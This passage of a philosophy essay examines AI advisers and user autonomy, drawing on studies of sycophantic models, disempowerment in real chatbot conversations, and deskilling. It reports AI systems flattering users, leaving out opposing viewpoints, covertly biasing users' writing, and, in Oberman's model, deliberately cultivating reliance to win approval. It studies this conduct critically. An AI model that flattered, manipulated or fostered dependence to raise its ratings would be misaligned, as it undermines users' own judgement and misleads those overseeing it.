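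The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and said less about that person's point of view. These omissions may be how it caused the harm. If the nurse asks about leaving her brother to look after their parents, an adviser could tell her nothing false and still subvert her reflection by never bringing up his view. She would then endorse the advice as fair without having seen what it left out.

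In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied why people return to an AI model. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

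Wanting to feel understood is a good reason to talk to someone. But a user who returns to an adviser for that reason has endorsed it as company, not necessarily the way it reaches its recommendations. Martin might sincerely say that he wouldn't be without his adviser, and mean only that he enjoys talking to it in the evenings.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that after a single conversation with a sycophantic model, people felt more strongly that they had talked their problem through enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. Both effects were small, roughly a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation. They matter because friends and relatives are the people most likely to raise a doubt about the adviser, and they can't do so if the user never discusses the question with them.

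The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave AI advice to 1,500 people in 30 decision settings. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and offered more considerations on their side. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the shift away from initial leanings without making people like the model more.

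The difference may come from the subject matter. The other two studies were about personal problems, many of them conflicts in which people badly want to hear that they behaved well. The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study came from across economics and the social sciences, where people may have less pride at stake and more to learn. If so, the nurse's approval is better evidence when she has asked about pensions than when she has asked about her brother. Even then, changing her mind on advice doesn't show that her thinking improved, since the Bayreuth chatbot changed minds too.

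### What users approve of, and later regret

These experiments put people in situations that researchers had designed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied real use in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' private messages. They looked for conversations that could leave a user holding false beliefs, making value judgements that weren't really hers, or acting against her values.

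Like Dworkin, Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to hand authority to others. They ask whether the result fits the person's own values, rather than counting deference itself as harm. Since those values rarely appear in a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. In a severe case of distorted value judgement, for example, a user might systematically hand moral questions to the model and say that she trusts only its guidance.

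Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where a user is most likely to want a personal adviser, had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

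The model usually hadn't pushed users. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and it answered with verdicts on their partners or complete scripts for messages, which they mostly accepted. This makes it harder to call the model a manipulator. A user who asks for a verdict, gets one and is pleased with it seems to have what she endorsed. Whether that endorsement is her own depends on how she came to want verdicts, which one conversation can't show. The risk was also higher when users were in distress, and about 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Someone in that state may want relief more than advice.

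Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. People who leave ratings may not be typical, but a company that treated these ratings as endorsement would have been misled.

Users sometimes returned to the same conversation after acting. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that the user had acted against her own values, typically by sending a partner, former partner or relative a message the model had drafted. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". "It wasn't me" is almost exactly what Dworkin meant by a motive that is alien to the person. Regret alone wouldn't show that a message was inauthentic, because people also regret honest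 messages that go badly.

Ratings fell below average in these cases, but this offers limited reassurance because the researchers often identified the cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Where users had taken on false beliefs and acted on them, ratings stayed above average, and most of these users continued to hold the false beliefs. Regret can therefore reveal some failures of procedural independence, but not those in which the user still believes what misled her.

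### Noticing that advice has worked

People can be wrong about what moves them, as Lai and colleagues found when they asked why people wanted help with emails, so the simpler check of asking users whether the adviser influenced them can fail. Moral advice may be especially hard to check this way, because someone who has absorbed an adviser's view of what relatives owe each other may think of it as her own. In their week of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted messages they had sent, but none who showed signs of having taken on value judgements that weren't their own. They don't treat this as evidence that it never happened, because their method relied on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation.

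So if the nurse says that the adviser hasn't changed her mind about what she owes her brother, her report is weak evidence. A record of what she thought beforehand would be stronger. Before giving an opinion, the adviser could ask which way she is leaning, then show her that answer later. She might find that she has changed her mind for reasons she can defend, or that she can't say why she changed it.

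### When approval grows with reliance

Over a long relationship, approval may become an even worse check. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen. Each time the adviser speaks, the user either follows its suggestion or does what she would have done without it. Some messages build reliance, making her more likely to follow its suggestions, and this reliance fades when those messages stop.

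Suppose the system's only aim is to win approval. In Oberman's model, approval depends on both how useful an answer is and how much the user already relies on the adviser, because someone who has stopped second-guessing it will rate the same answer higher. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval a little now but raises it in every later exchange. The system therefore does best by simply answering if the relationship is short, and by building reliance first if it is long. In one worked example, the best strategy changes between sessions of 15 and 16 exchanges, though those numbers depend on the figures Oberman chose.

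No single message needs to look harmful. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later he follows every turn and couldn't work out the route himself. This loss of skill is a separate problem from his approval. If someone asked whether he was happy with the directions, he would probably say yes, partly because he had stopped checking them, so his approval has grown along with the reliance it was supposed to check.

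Oberman's model assumes that approval rises with reliance, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. Their other ratings of the conversations stayed level or fell slightly. Oberman's model also leaves out users who take in the advice and then form a different plan of their own. It therefore fits Martin, who follows suggestions by reflex, better than the nurse when she weighs the adviser's reasons.

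Oberman concludes that protection has to come from limits the conversation can't change. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence would limit how much control a user could lose in future, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reward for building reliance. Neither would undo the effects of past advice. Wiping also has a particular drawback here, because the adviser would lose its record of what the user used to think and which suggestions went wrong. Keeping that record where the user can read it but the adviser can't use it to win her over might avoid this problem.

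### Signs of failure and who could see them

The user is best placed to see some of the signs. She may notice that she can't name a mistake the adviser has made, or that all her reasons for trusting it came from the adviser itself. She may reread a message she sent and not recognise herself in it. But she is badly placed to spot a false belief she still holds or to judge how much the adviser has influenced her.

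Friends and relatives can see changes in the nurse that she can't. Her brother might notice that she no longer rings him before making a decision, or that she now describes their parents in phrases he has never heard her use. He would like her to take the clinic job, so he isn't neutral. His doubts give her a reason to look again at the adviser, but they don't prove that something is wrong with it.

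Unlike the others in this list, a company can compare many users. It could make the adviser warmer for some of them without changing the quality of its advice, and see whether their approval rises. It could also compare what people say right after a recommendation with what they say a month later. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Looking for those patterns requires care with people's privacy, and a company that profits from frequent use has a reason not to look thoroughly.

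Outside auditors don't have that stake. For questions with a right answer, they could repeat the Bayreuth design and measure how often people follow an adviser when it is wrong. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms should have to document a client-specific reason before recommending a product that is worse than an equivalent one in every circumstance. They also suggest that firms record the alternatives they considered, and that unusually low satisfaction prompt a review. For a question like the nurse's, which has no agreed answer, auditors could change details that shouldn't matter to her, such as which employer pays for referrals, and see whether the recommendation changes.

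If any of these people find a problem, the adviser shouldn't settle it by asking the nurse whether she still approves, because her answer could have the same fault as the last one. She could instead spend a fortnight without the adviser, read an account of its record written by somebody else, talk it over with a friend who has no preference about which job she takes, and then decide.

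## When dependence on the adviser is itself the problem

Suppose the nurse took the clinic job, and five years later she consults the adviser about nearly everything, including her holidays, how often she sees her friends and how to answer her brother's messages. She knows its record, including its failures, and nobody flattered her into relying on it. When her brother asks whether she minds living like this, she says she likes it, and she means it. As far as she can tell, she could stop tonight. She seems to pass every part of the test, but many philosophers would doubt that she governs her own life. Their doubts come mostly from cases in which one person defers to another.

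### The wife, the slave and the butler

The best-known case is the Deferential Wife, from Thomas Hill's 1973 essay on servility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes his description. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. He doesn't defer to her on other matters in return. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him. If nothing subverted the reflection behind this attitude, she meets both conditions of Dworkin's 1981 formula.

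Many real wives defer because their husbands control the money or would punish them for refusing, and in those cases the problem is their circumstances. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives* (2023), therefore assumes that the wife faces no threats and has decent alternatives. He admits that this is unrealistic, but it lets him ask whether deference is a problem in itself.

The willing slave agrees to obey and also gives up the power to stop. Walsh thinks giving up that power makes his case different. On her view, a person can autonomously submit every day for the rest of her life, but she can't autonomously make tomorrow's submission compulsory. As long as the nurse can still stop, she is more like the wife.

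Stevens, the butler in *The Remains of the Day*, reflects a good deal, which makes him a harder case for Dworkin. His employer, Lord Darlington, died in disgrace as a Nazi sympathiser. On a motoring trip in 1956, Stevens hears a villager argue that dignity belongs to everyone, not only to gentlemen. He considers this conscientiously, but Vice points out that Stevens has already decided it is wrong. He remembers an evening when Darlington's guests amused themselves by asking him about world affairs, and he treats his failure to answer as proof that such matters are beyond butlers. Near the end he admits that he trusted Darlington's wisdom and can't even say "I made my own mistakes".

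Dworkin could reply that Stevens lacks procedural independence, since his father was a butler and pre-war England offered him few other roles. Vice answers that this upbringing left his critical abilities intact. He has a chance to use them on his journey but turns back. She thinks he has identified so completely with an ideal butler that he screens out any thought that threatens the ideal and can no longer give up its values. But being unable to give up a value isn't a fault in itself, and Vice says she might be unable to give up her own vegetarianism. It is a fault in Stevens because of the content of his values, so she concludes that a purely procedural account can't explain his case.

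### What the critics would ask of an adviser

Critics of procedural accounts broadly favour either a strong or a weak substantive account of autonomy. On a strong account, some preferences, such as a preference to be subservient, can't be autonomous because of their content. On a weak account, any preference can be autonomous, but the person must have attitudes or abilities with some moral content, such as self-respect. In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Jonathan Knutzen illustrates the difference with Adam and Eve. A strong account might require them to leave the fruit alone to be autonomous. On a weak account, they can eat it and still be autonomous, provided they can appreciate the reasons for and against doing so.

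Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people have actual power over the important matters in their lives. In her view, even a thoughtful, contented feudal serf isn't autonomous, because his lord controls most of his daily affairs. Walsh groups Oshana with the strong substantive theorists and quotes her as saying that someone who "abdicates his choices is not fully autonomous", even if he keeps the ability to make them. An adviser that followed Oshana would refuse to run the nurse's life, however much she wanted it to. It would also have to consider her circumstances. If the clinic made its staff follow the adviser's career plans, for example, her approval of those plans wouldn't give her power over them.

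Garnett reports that Natalie Stoljar, among others, traces the wife's lack of autonomy to the false values she acts on. Paul Benson's example of an eighteen-year-old student shows why this view is attractive. The student does well in her studies and has many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money trying to acquire it. She might endorse all this on reflection, because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. On Stoljar's view, an adviser would need to challenge that idea, because only helping her choose a beauty treatment would leave the real obstacle to her autonomy in place.

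Garnett objects that people who act on false values govern themselves badly but still govern themselves, just as a country can govern itself badly without anyone else ruling it. This seems right, and it matters especially for an adviser. Suppose the nurse believes that daughters owe their parents more than sons do. An adviser that discounted her preferences because it thought this belief false would be replacing her values with its own. It can explain why it disagrees while still treating the view as her own.

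Benson came to think that autonomous people must have a sense of their own worth, including a belief that they are competent to answer for what they do. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable. She comes to believe she is, because she trusts him and the medical opinion behind him. She can still reason well, but she no longer thinks her reasoning entitles her to act. An adviser could have a similar effect without insulting anyone. If it improves every plan the nurse makes, she may conclude that her plans always need improving. On Benson's view, the adviser should tell her when her own plan was already good. Unearned praise would not be a substitute, at least if Carolyn McLeod is right that autonomy requires *justified* self-trust.

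**Knutzen** favours accounts on which autonomy requires the capacity to recognise and respond to genuine reasons. One of his objections to purely formal views is that they treat facts and values differently without good cause. If the adviser deceived the nurse about the clinic's pay, either kind of theory could explain how that undermined her autonomy. But suppose she could no longer see her own exhaustion as a reason to rest. A formal theory couldn't count this against her autonomy if her desires were in order and nobody had interfered with them. Knutzen's requirement concerns what she can appreciate, so she could see the reason, ignore it and still meet the requirement. On his view, the adviser would have to show her the reasons behind its verdicts and notice if she could no longer see them for herself.

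Andrea Westlund argues that to be autonomous, a person must be ready to answer for her commitments when other people challenge them. She imagines two women with fundamentalist beliefs who both accept a subordinate position. One is willing to take up her critics' questions, even though their arguments don't convince her, and Westlund considers her autonomous but not the other, who refuses. Westlund regards this condition as formal because it doesn't depend on which beliefs the woman defends.

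If the nurse's brother asks why she isn't coming home for Christmas, she may do well to start with "the adviser suggested it." She could add that it noticed how exhausted she was after her last three visits, and that she thinks it was right. She could also explain why she trusts it on such matters. If she has nothing to add, she is in the position Walsh describes, where a person's justifications always end in someone else's conclusions. Westlund's condition therefore gives an adviser a reason to explain its advice in terms that a user can repeat, question and reject.

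One weakness of the condition is that confident people can answer for almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Benson's student might defend the beauty norms very well. An adviser could also give the nurse arguments, and she could recite them to her brother without having weighed them. Better evidence would be how she handles an objection that neither she nor the adviser has prepared for.

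### Obeying a will and trusting a judgement

The Deferential Wife may be a misleading model for someone who relies on advice. On Garnett's definition, one person defers to another if she is disposed to treat the fact that the other wants something, whatever it is, as in itself an especially weighty reason to bring it about. The wife invites certain guests because her husband wants them, and she would have had just as much reason to invite others if he had wanted them instead. A robber's victim is in a similar position, because the threat gives the victim a weighty reason to do whatever the robber wants. Garnett concludes that the wife lets someone else rule her, even though nobody threatens her.

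Deferring to an expert is different. Garnett imagines that his doctor recommends one medicine and then leaves the room. He reads an email on her screen in which she admits that she wants to harm him and thinks another medicine would be best for his condition. If he still defers to her expertise, he takes the other medicine, because he was relying on her judgement and not on what she wanted.

Unlike the wife, the nurse defers to the adviser because she thinks it judges well. She is more like Stevens, who trusted his employer's wisdom as well as carrying out his wishes. She may still lack autonomy, since Garnett allows that deferring to someone's judgement can undermine it too. It would be a sign of trouble if she kept following the adviser after learning that its judgement on some matter was poor. Another sign would be that she could always find reasons for whatever it suggested. Garnett treats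 a similar pattern as a sign of hidden deference between people.

Garnett also argues that we can call the wife both autonomous and oppressed. Using Clare Chambers's distinction, he says she has second-order autonomy, because she chose her way of life, but lacks first-order autonomy within it. Dworkin's volunteer soldier is in much the same position. Garnett thinks a life like the wife's is missing something valuable even if she chose it freely, because someone else in effect decides how she lives. An adviser could accept this and still respect the nurse's choice by telling her plainly what she might be giving up and then continuing to help her.

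### In defence of people who choose to obey

Defenders of procedural accounts think the critics risk insulting the people they want to help. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they value the propriety and social standing that come with it. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes of patriarchy. Marilyn Friedman makes a similar point about a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman thinks coercion makes the woman's choice less likely to reflect what she cares about, but that it still can. She adds that the woman is less autonomous than someone who rejects such norms altogether.

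A substantive account can also make interference look easier to justify, because we seem to have less reason to respect a choice that isn't autonomous. Walsh cites Oshana's own statement that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a person's autonomy. An adviser that accepted this might withhold a recommendation from a devout user because it thought her religion had made her too obedient. Christman avoids the problem by allowing that autonomous people can have subservient or demeaning desires, which he doesn't consider a defect in his theory.

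Walsh thinks we can still use a procedural account to detect oppression if we look at a choice over time. A student may choose nursing carefully, after years in which her family praised her for looking after a sick sibling and her school counsellor steered her towards the job. Those years count against the autonomy of her choice, but she may still have chosen well for herself. She might instead have drifted into nursing and embraced it later. Walsh says a choice is autonomous if the person can see her options and connect them to her own life or values. A nun who has vowed obedience can meet this standard even if she thinks leaving would be wicked, as long as she can still see leaving as something she could do. The nurse meets it if she can still imagine planning Christmas without the adviser.

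In *Autonomy's Substance* (2015), Freyenhagen argues that the two sides have misdescribed their disagreement. "Content-neutral", the usual label for procedural accounts, can mean that a theory doesn't restrict what people choose, or that it doesn't restrict their reasons for choosing it. Some writers use it for a theory with no normative content at all, and Freyenhagen thinks no theory of autonomy could be neutral in that sense. Dworkin's procedural independence excludes manipulation, which we can't identify without some standard of how people ought to influence one another. People can exercise critical reflection well or badly, so it involves a standard too. Even Mill isn't neutral about outcomes, since he rejects slavery contracts.

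Freyenhagen would ask instead whether reasonable people who disagree about how to live could all accept the values a theory relies on. He is writing about when the law should grant adults their full liberal rights, but his question suits an adviser that serves both monks and atheists. Such people could probably all accept a ban on manipulation, but not a rule that nobody can autonomously want a life of obedience. Westlund's and Benson's conditions fall between these two, and whether everyone could accept them depends on how demanding each condition is.

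### Losing the practice of choosing

Even if the nurse was fully autonomous when she began to rely on the adviser, relying on it may change her. Mill gave the classic argument for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation, while someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, judge and hold to his decision. Mill thought these powers, like muscles, improve only with use, so a person who follows custom gets no practice in them, even when the custom is good.

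Mill added that it matters what kind of people we are as well as what we do. He granted that someone might be guided onto a good path without using these faculties, but asked what that person's worth as a human being would then be. Dworkin can accept the claim about practice, since a person who can no longer judge may also be unable to judge her adviser. He has to be more careful with the claim about worth, because if it means that a life of independent choice is better than a monk's, it favours one way of living over others.

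The claim about practice also has limits. The nurse exercises judgement whenever she checks a recommendation or decides that a question isn't one for the adviser. Good advice can also teach her, as a senior colleague's does. And nobody can practise everything, so she may use the time she saves on phone contracts to make harder choices. Losing practice matters when she stops using abilities she needs.

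In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) study domain-specific autonomy, which is a person's capacity to govern her own actions within a particular area of skill or activity, rather than in a single choice or across her whole life. Its two parts are skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the area, and authentic value-formation, the capacity to form values and preferences there that are really one's own. A person can lose either part in one area and keep both in the others. Some losses aren't bad, since a programmer who codes less well unaided may still achieve more of what she wants with an AI assistant. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

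Competence includes knowing when to doubt a result. A radiographer can see when a patient has breathed during a scan and knows that this spoils the image. AI systems usually don't warn users when an answer is unreliable, so users tend either to trust them too much or to ignore good advice. An adviser that sounds equally sure about train times and about her brother doesn't help the nurse decide which answer to check.

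### What people lose when they rely on AI

The evidence that skills decline is suggestive but uneven. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech, in which auditors who had mainly worked with support software were less able to do audit tasks than others with similar experience. In a 2023 study by Wessel, financial professionals reported that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers' data and about how to do the work unaided. The auditor study bears more directly on ability, because the financial professionals were judging themselves, and people can misjudge what they have forgotten.

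Other work has found that doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. That could be a loss, or it could be accurate if the doctors had learned that the system was better than they were. Lower confidence is harmful when it stops people from overruling advice they have good reason to reject. Benson raises a similar worry about the physician's wife, who reasoned soundly but no longer trusted her own reasoning.

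People may also fail to acquire a skill. Darvishi and colleagues (2024) studied students who reviewed each other's work with prompts from an AI tool. When the researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments, and more of their feedback needed revision. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't quite deskilling, since the study didn't look at long-term effects. The students may have been no worse than before they had the tool, but doing good reviews with it hadn't taught them to review well on their own.

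In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system and then did a second task without it. They went on making more errors than people who had never had its help, and those who trusted the system more made more errors. Turning an adviser off therefore doesn't always immediately return a person to her own judgement. The experiment had only one follow-up task, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

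Values can shift in a similar way. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. Their posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, tended to favour the same side. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits with who she is. They think lost competence is easier to repair than altered values, since a person whose values have changed may not think anything needs repairing.

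Most of this evidence comes from professional work or short experiments, and much of it concerns systems older than the advisers people use now. None of it covers someone who asks an AI adviser about her family and friends for five years. Her choices about them may depend less on technical skill than on knowing what she cares about. Talking to the adviser might keep her in practice at working that out, but she might lose the ability if she lets the adviser tell her what she cares about.

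If she did lose that knowledge, her endorsement would lose much of its basis. At the start, she could judge whether the adviser's suggestions were better than what she would have done. If she no longer forms her own view about when to visit her parents, she has nothing to compare the suggestions with, and she is less able to review the arrangement. A procedural theorist therefore has reason to care about some kinds of dependence without thinking that independence is a better way to live.

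### What a defender of Dworkin could accept

A defender of Dworkin could take a modest condition from each of the critics except Stoljar. Westlund's is that a user must be ready to say why she relies on the adviser and to consider an objection. The nun and the atheist can both do this. The condition would exclude someone who can't consider any question about her obedience, but Dworkin's 1988 definition already excludes her.

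Dworkin could adopt Oshana's requirement that the user have real power to stop using the adviser, which means more than a button that closes her account. If nobody else knows how her bills get paid, or she has kept up only the friendships that go through the adviser, she may be free to leave only in theory. He would reject Oshana's further claim that people must keep making the important decisions themselves.

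Mill's argument about practice and the evidence on skill support a condition about competence. The user should still be able to tell roughly when the adviser is serving her badly, and to manage without it while she finds other help. How much skill she needs depends on the matter. Martin can forget how to compare phone contracts, because he would soon notice a bad bill and could ask someone else. He has more reason to keep his own sense of what he owes his son, because he has no similar way to notice bad advice about that.

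Benson's condition is acceptable if it requires only enough self-trust to disagree. A humble person, or one who believes she is a sinner, can still think "that's wrong for me" and act on it. Requiring high self-esteem would exclude many religious and modest people for no good reason. Knutzen's condition is harder to adopt because someone has to say which reasons are "genuine." Dworkin's defender could require that the user be able to notice and weigh considerations that she or others raise, and let her decide what they are worth. Knutzen would probably think this too weak, but a stronger version would bring back the adviser's view of what matters.

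These conditions restrict how a person holds to a way of life, but leave her free to choose an obedient one. They also distinguish people whom the 1981 formula would treat alike. A wife who defers to her husband may satisfy all of them if she knows what she would otherwise want and can explain to a sceptical friend why she lives this way. The wife in Hill's example probably doesn't, because she has so few interests of her own to compare with her husband's. Stevens can explain himself at length, but he settles his answer before he considers the villager's objection. The nurse's case depends on whether, when her brother says the adviser is wrong about Christmas, she can consider that without first asking the adviser what to think.

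## Choosing how much to say

To help the nurse keep forming her own views, an adviser can do more than inform, recommend or decide. When she asks about the two jobs, it could ask her questions, warn her that one part of the choice matters more than it seems, set out the options, or give her the evidence for and against the job she already prefers. In all four cases, it withholds its recommendation. It could also recommend a job with reasons, or accept one for her unless she objects by Friday. Each of these six responses usually settles more of the choice than the one before.

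### Questions and warnings

A question such as "Which would you regret more in five years?" leaves the nurse to supply the considerations, weigh them and reach an answer. This takes her time, and it doesn't help if the adviser knows something she doesn't. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared questions with ordinary answers. In the study, 3,793 adults in the UK and US worked through short scenarios, most of which contained a well-known trap. One group had no AI, a second could choose to chat with an AI assistant called Pip, and a third had to message Pip before answering. The fourth had to message a version of Pip that the researchers had instructed to ask open-ended questions instead of giving answers.

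BIT measured how far people's answers depended on a detail that shouldn't have changed them. In one scenario, a taxi driver has taken a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time instead of one with a 15% rate. It remains the better route for the next trip, whether or not the passenger caught the flight. In another, a club has already paid for a hotel room when a library offers it a better room for free. In a third, people estimated how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900) after comparing the figure with either 100 or 50,000, which they knew to be random. The first two rows of the table show the effect of the irrelevant detail in percentage points, and the last shows the difference between median estimates.

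| Detail that varied | No AI | Pip optional | Pip gave answers | Pip asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the passenger caught the flight | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| How much the club had already paid | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| The random number | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Answers helped far more than questions. The small benefits of questions here could be due to chance. These scenarios have right answers, and Pip could usually supply them.

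The questions did affect how participants judged a moral dilemma. Participants judged whether someone may divert a runaway train, killing one person to save five, and whether someone may push a man off a bridge to his death to save the five. Most people accept the first and reject the second. In the group that Pip questioned, the gap between the two judgements was about 14 points smaller, perhaps because the questions drew attention to what the cases have in common. The smaller gap isn't clearly an improvement, since BIT notes a Kantian reason to treat the cases differently: pushing the man uses him as a means. But the result suggests that an adviser can shift people's moral views without giving any of its own.

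The trial's results are less certain than its size suggests. In the group without AI, 94% of those who started finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the version of Pip that gave answers and 65% of those who had to consult the version that asked questions. The people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that some of the effects could reverse in the worst case. When the researchers took Pip away and set two new scenarios, they found no significant differences between the groups, so a few minutes of questions hadn't taught people to avoid the traps on their own.

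The adviser should therefore tell the nurse what each job pays after rent. It makes more sense to ask her questions about her brother, because she knows him and the adviser doesn't.

A warning also leaves the answer to the user, but it directs her attention. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, summarises an experiment from their working paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

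Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Showing players a move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer to decide. A warning alone improved the move less but led to stronger play afterwards. INSEAD Knowledge's version of the article quotes a player who "got lazy and just trusted" the suggested moves. Warnings gave experts over 70% of the benefit of suggested moves, but weaker players gained less from warnings.

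Laziness may not be the whole explanation. According to *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), which also studied chess, the objectively best move can lead to a position the player finds hard to handle. An adviser that can step in only once should therefore suggest the move with the best expected result given how the person will play afterwards. Similarly, the hospital job might be better for someone willing to renegotiate her shifts every month but worse for the nurse, who hates asking.

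A chess program can calculate which moments are critical, but an adviser that tells the nurse to look hard at the weekend rota is judging what matters in her life. Before it gives such a warning, it should know enough about her priorities to think she would agree that the rota deserves attention.

### Options and evidence

A list of options leaves the comparison to the user, but the adviser chooses what goes on the list. If the nurse sees only the two offers, she may not think of asking the hospital for longer shifts on fewer days. A list of fifteen possibilities, though, might be too much for her to compare. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that people can lose agency when complex decisions overwhelm them, and lose autonomy when someone else frames their choices.

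A useless option can still influence what people choose. BIT offered people an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is worse than getting both for the same price. Marketers call this a decoy because it can make the print and online subscription look like a bargain. The decoy affected people who had to consult the version of Pip that gave answers about 20 percentage points more than it affected people without AI. In BIT's own testing, Pip could correctly identify the decoy and then call the print and online subscription the most logical choice by comparing it with the decoy.

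In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which gives more help than a list but doesn't make a recommendation. The system can filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user chooses which to investigate and asks for the evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects one disease, for example, could ask what counts against it and how well another would explain the symptoms. If the nurse were leaning towards the hospital, the adviser could tell her that it pays more even after rent, but that its rota would leave her one free weekend a month to see her parents. She would start from her own idea and make the decision herself, but the method works only if she makes the effort to read the evidence.

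Studies conflict on whether giving people evidence without a recommendation improves their decisions. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate and relied less on the AI when they received only evidence than when they received a recommendation, though they also rejected slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit when 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median, using 20 facts about them such as age, education and whether they worked part-time. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

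Kornowicz scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The average score was 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's recommendation, 0.200 for people without AI, and 0.230 for people who could call up evidence on both sides. These differences were not statistically significant. Of the 91 people who could call up the evidence, only 57 did so in every round.

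When describing how they decided, these 91 people mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the strangers, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. They may have written about the AI instead. But the result gives some reason to doubt that withholding a recommendation is enough to keep people working through the details themselves.

Two differences between the studies might explain their results. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz hid it behind buttons and used an AI that was only slightly more accurate than unaided participants. An adviser using this form should probably show the nurse the main points on each side without waiting for her to ask.

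In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked at how people decide as well as how often they are right. They had 290 people in the UK judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who got recommendations were quickest, at 29 seconds per decision, and those who got only evidence were slowest, at 49.

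Benk and Miller then separated two things that accuracy combines. One is sensitivity, or how well someone distinguishes themes that are present from those that are absent. The other is the criterion, or how much evidence she needs before saying yes:

- Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes she accepts, F is the share of absent themes she wrongly accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of absent ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 2% of absent ones has about the same sensitivity but a criterion of about 1, so she needs much stronger evidence before she accepts a theme.

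Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no help, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Evidence alone made no detectable difference. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from absent ones, but recommendations shifted their criterion just as much. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and for a forensic analyst it could mean more false accusations. But people without AI were already very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them slightly closer to neutral.

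Whether the shift is a fault in the advice depends partly on the nurse. She may be happy to need less persuading when a good adviser agrees with her. But if she doesn't know that recommendations have this effect, she doesn't take it into account when she endorses them.

### Recommending and acting

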